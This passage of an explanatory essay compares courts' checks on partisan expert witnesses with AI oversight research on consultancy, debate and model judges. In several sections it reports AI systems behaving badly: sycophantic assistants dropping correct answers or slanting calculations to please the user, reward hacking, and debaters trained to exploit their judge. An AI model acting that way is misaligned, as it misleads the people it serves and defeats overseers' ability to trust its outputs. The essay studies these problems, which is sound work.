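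Rule 702, which contains the modern version of the test, changed in 2023 because many courts had let juries weigh the rule's requirements when judges should have first decided whether they were met (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The side calling the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. If a judge thinks there is only a 40% chance that an engineer used a reliable test for damage to wood, the judge must exclude the opinion. Before 2023, some judges would have admitted it and left their doubts to the jury. The amendment also requires the opinion to reflect a reliable use of the method, which targets experts who overstate what a sound method shows.

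Judges may not be well prepared for this work. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges for a 2001 study and found that only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable or for a method to have an error rate.

Even a judge who understands both would miss much partisanship, because an expert can favor the hiring side while using a respectable method. In Murrie and Boccaccini's staged consultation, all the experts scored the offenders on the same established instruments, so a judge screening methods would have had no reason to admit one side's scores and exclude the other's. Screening could still help indirectly if judges preferred methods that leave less to the expert's judgment, since the gap between the sides was smaller on the Static-99R than on the PCL-R.

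### Questioning the expert

In cross-examination, the other side's lawyer questions the expert in front of the judge and jury. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". A landlord's lawyer could ask the tenant's expert about the fee, past work for tenants, and a textbook that contradicts the expert's opinion. The lawyer could also ask whether that opinion would change if the scratches went through the varnish into the wood. If the expert says yes, the jury learns that the opinion depends on how deep the scratches are.

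Cross-examination works best on experts who have hidden something or contradicted themselves. An expert who has drifted toward the hiring side without noticing has hidden nothing, and can answer every question honestly with reasons from the case file. The lawyer also needs to know enough about the subject to find the weak point.

Jurors don't reliably spot flaws in expert evidence on their own. In 2009 Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Núñez had 248 people eligible for jury service read about a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert described his own research on children's memory. Some participants read about a sound study, and others read about a study with one of three flaws: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter whose expectations could have affected the children. Participants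 rated the evidence as worse only when the control group was missing.

Jacqueline Austin and Kovera reported in 2015 that a scientifically informed cross-examination could make jurors notice a missing control group. But McAuliff's participants had noticed that flaw without help, so it is less clear whether questioning would expose the subtler flaws.

Users can question an assistant too, but its reactions reveal less than a witness's. When a witness backs down, the jury has some reason to doubt the original testimony. Yao and colleagues found that assistants often abandon correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?", so an assistant that backs down may have been right the first time. The tenant would learn more by asking which rule covers pets and then looking it up.

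### Two experts instead of one

An opposing expert can explain flaws that a lawyer would miss, and has the client's support in looking for them. In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested whether this helps jurors. Their mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed, and some also read testimony from a prosecution expert. The second expert made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at telling good research from bad, whether or not that expert addressed the research methods. An honest expert could therefore lose as much credibility as a partisan one.

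Jurors also can't find the truth just by averaging the two experts' scores. Suppose an impartial expert would give an offender 26 on the PCL-R. If the prosecution's expert scores him 1.5 points too high and the defence's expert scores him 1.5 points too low, the average is still 26. If only the prosecution's expert is biased, by 3 points, the average is 27.5. The staged consultation couldn't show whether the bias was on one side or both.

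Australian courts and tribunals developed another way to use opposing experts, called *concurrent evidence* or, informally, hot-tubbing. The experts meet before the hearing and write a joint report that lists where they agree, where they disagree and why. They then give evidence together. The judge leads a discussion of the disagreements, the experts can question each other, and the lawyers also ask questions. English judges can also order this.

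Having experts testify together makes it easier for them to concede a point and harder to give an answer that another specialist in the room would recognise as nonsense. Judges and tribunal members who have used the practice tend to like it, but that isn't evidence that the experts became less partisan. There seems to be no experiment that randomly assigned experts to testify together or separately and then compared their bias. Critics such as the law professor Gary Edmond argue that the practice's supporters have an idealised picture of how scientists behave. A confident expert may also dominate the discussion.

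### A model that argues alone

In AI research, *consultancy* is an experiment in which one model argues for an answer and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half, much as the staged consultation assigned experts to sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy to imitate the reward signal in approval training, where the grader hears no opposing case.

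With half the assigned answers wrong, the judge's accuracy is:

accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

A judge who believes the consultant 95% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, scores ½ × 95% + ½ × 5% = 50%. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

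In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in 2023, using questions about stories that the human judges could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), when people played the consultant, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a lone expert can also do before a jury.

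Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. With debate, human judges reached 88% accuracy and weaker model judges reached 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, as well as on reading. Debate still beat consultancy with assigned answers, but when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

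### Why quotations matter so much

The difference between reading tasks and other tasks comes from what the judge lacks, which in a reading task is the text. Suppose a judge must decide whether the landlord can charge for the scratches, but hasn't seen the lease. A consultant for the tenant quotes clause 9, under which tenants don't pay for ordinary wear. In a debate, the landlord's side can add clause 10, under which damage by pets never counts as ordinary wear. If software confirms that both quotations match the lease, the judge has the decisive fact and hardly needs to evaluate the arguments.

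The judge in this example needs both the opponent, who protects against selective evidence, and the software, which protects against invented evidence. Without the software, the tenant's side could invent a clause 11 that makes an exception for dogs, and the judge would have to guess which debater was lying. In Khan's experiments, judges could see which quotations matched the story, but the reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task received neither the passage nor an opposing argument.

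If the judge has already read the lease, the landlord's debater adds little by quoting it. The remaining dispute might be whether a faint mark counts as damage, which no quotation can settle. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate weakens when judges can see the passage. This suggests that some of the gain in the earlier experiments came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason.

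### A critic who is free to agree

Assigning answers makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, because a real assistant doesn't defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by having one model, the proposer, write its own answer and argue for it. In the debates, a critic then decided whether to agree. This is closer to concurrent evidence than to a contest between hired experts, because the critic can concede.

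The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. A weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers with a score for recognising wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

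| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | –0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
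| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. A stronger debater was clearly not enough, since the second pair in the table had a wider gap in solving ability than the first and gained nothing. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judges did much less checking of their own once there was a critic, instead summarising the disagreement as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

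Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals matters more in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. Letting the judge ask questions also had no significant effect in a preliminary test. This is weak evidence against cross-examination, because an opposing lawyer has usually prepared with an expert, while these judges knew less than the models they were questioning.

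### People and models as judges

Some recent experiments test whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after consultancies.

Carro and colleagues used 100 disputes about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn. They weren't told what the judge believed, so they couldn't tailor their arguments to it. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken view of the wider topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

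The improvement is real but modest. Guessing between two statements gives 50%, and the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy on those questions rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was far from significant (p = 1.0). Groups did better than individuals. When several people voted and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

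Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Adding more model judges didn't reliably help. When similar models discussed a case in a group, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. These results matter for training because developers would mostly use models as judges, since people are too slow and expensive.

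Some researchers have nevertheless trained models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task properly). They cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

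### When the better arguer wins

A debate rewards whatever persuades the judge, and truth is only part of what persuades. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side's arguments contained a bias. Most sided with the biased debater, and fewer than a third could identify that debater when asked afterwards. Of the eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies, only two chose the biased side, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight people are too few to prove that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge, but people can learn to do it.

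Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of advocacy sways AI judges in legal disputes. They chose 15 appeals in which the real judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the parties. Twenty set-ups of judge models then read the facts and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and decided who should win.

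Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so a judge unaffected by the advocates' skill would side with each of them about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this:

persuadability = |wins for advocate A – wins for advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

The score is how far the more successful advocate's win rate exceeds 50%, so winning 75 trials out of 100 gives 0.25. The average over all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the more successful advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. In the most unequal pairs, that advocate's win rate ranged from 63% to over 90%, depending on the judge.

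The experiment can't show that good advocates led the judges into error, because the cases had no agreed right answer and a better argument should sometimes win. Substance appears to have mattered, since advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat copies of themselves without one in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments.

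The order of the arguments also mattered more than it should. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties, the judges reversed between 11% and 58% of their decisions. The 58% came from a small model that had seemed hard to persuade. It apparently couldn't tell the arguments apart and was choosing almost at random.

A developer can reduce the problem of unequal skill more easily than a court can. A rich client can hire a better expert than a poor client can, but two copies of the same model are equally skilled, and a judge can hear the two sides in both orders. In some cases, though, the wrong answer is still easier to make convincing.

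Hearing both sides may also reduce sycophancy. Suttle and Lillis had AI judges decide a case without any arguments, then gave them an argument for the party they had ruled against. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision 11% of the time when it read the argument in a fresh prompt and 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to its decision. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's result to sycophancy, and argue that having two opposing parties largely removes the problem because there is no single user to agree with.

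### Checking citations and calculations

Most of an assistant's answers will never be challenged by an opponent, but a developer can still screen them, as a judge screens an expert's methods. Software can look up every case an answer cites, compare every quotation with its source and redo every calculation. These checks would have caught the tenant's fictitious case *Harlow v. Denby* and the nonexistent articles cited in Hancock's declaration.

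Checking that a source supports a claim is harder than checking that the source exists. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research in which legal AI systems cited genuine cases for rulings the courts never made. A statute may also say exactly what the assistant claims but no longer be in force.

A second model could check for such problems, but it might accept the sources too readily. Molfetta and colleagues wrote 1,127 questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. They gave seven models source texts with subtle changes, such as a different effective date or a new exception. The prompt allowed the models to disregard text that looked misleading. The models still tended to follow authoritative-looking false information over what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more. The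 models were mostly small, and stronger ones might make this mistake less often. Even so, a checker should retrieve the official text rather than rely on the assistant's version.

An answer can also be slanted even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose local law lets the landlord charge only for the part of the door's useful life that remained. The door cost $600 and was 15 years old. If doors last 20 years, he can charge 5/20 of the price, or $150. An assistant could please the tenant by assuming 16 years, which gives $37.50, or please the landlord by assuming 30 years, which gives $300. Software would find no mistake in any of these calculations. Rule 702 requires an expert to have sufficient facts as well as a reliable method, and a useful check on an assistant would similarly include finding out where the 16 years came from.

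Selective evidence would pass all these checks. To catch it, a checker would have to search for what the answer left out, which is the job of an opposing expert.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

American courts are also deciding how to treat AI output that a party offers as evidence. Rule 702 already applies if an expert witness relied on the system, but it doesn't clearly apply if a police officer with no technical knowledge runs a facial recognition program and reports the match. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the starker example of a victim who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

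The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707, which would hold such evidence to the same standards as expert testimony, and published a draft for comment in August 2025. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" evidence was too broad. Some argued that the rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that courts already faced the problem, especially in criminal cases. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert to explain the system.

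In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being, and rewrote it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The committee that oversees the federal rules sent proposed Rule 707 back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The Advisory Committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. The rule is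 still a draft and may never become law. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider effort to write rules for AI.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules are mostly enough. Where they fall short, he would apply the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside court. The Advisory Committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies, because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

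A reliability standard like the one in Rule 707 could still let partisan evidence through. Suppose two assistants each answer 95% of legal questions correctly, but one assistant's mistakes all favour whoever is asking, while the other's favour nobody. A court that looked only at error rates would treat them alike. The notice requirement might do more to expose the bias. If the tenant had to tell her landlord in advance that she planned to offer an assistant's answer about the scratches, he could ask the assistant the same question as a landlord and show the court its answer.
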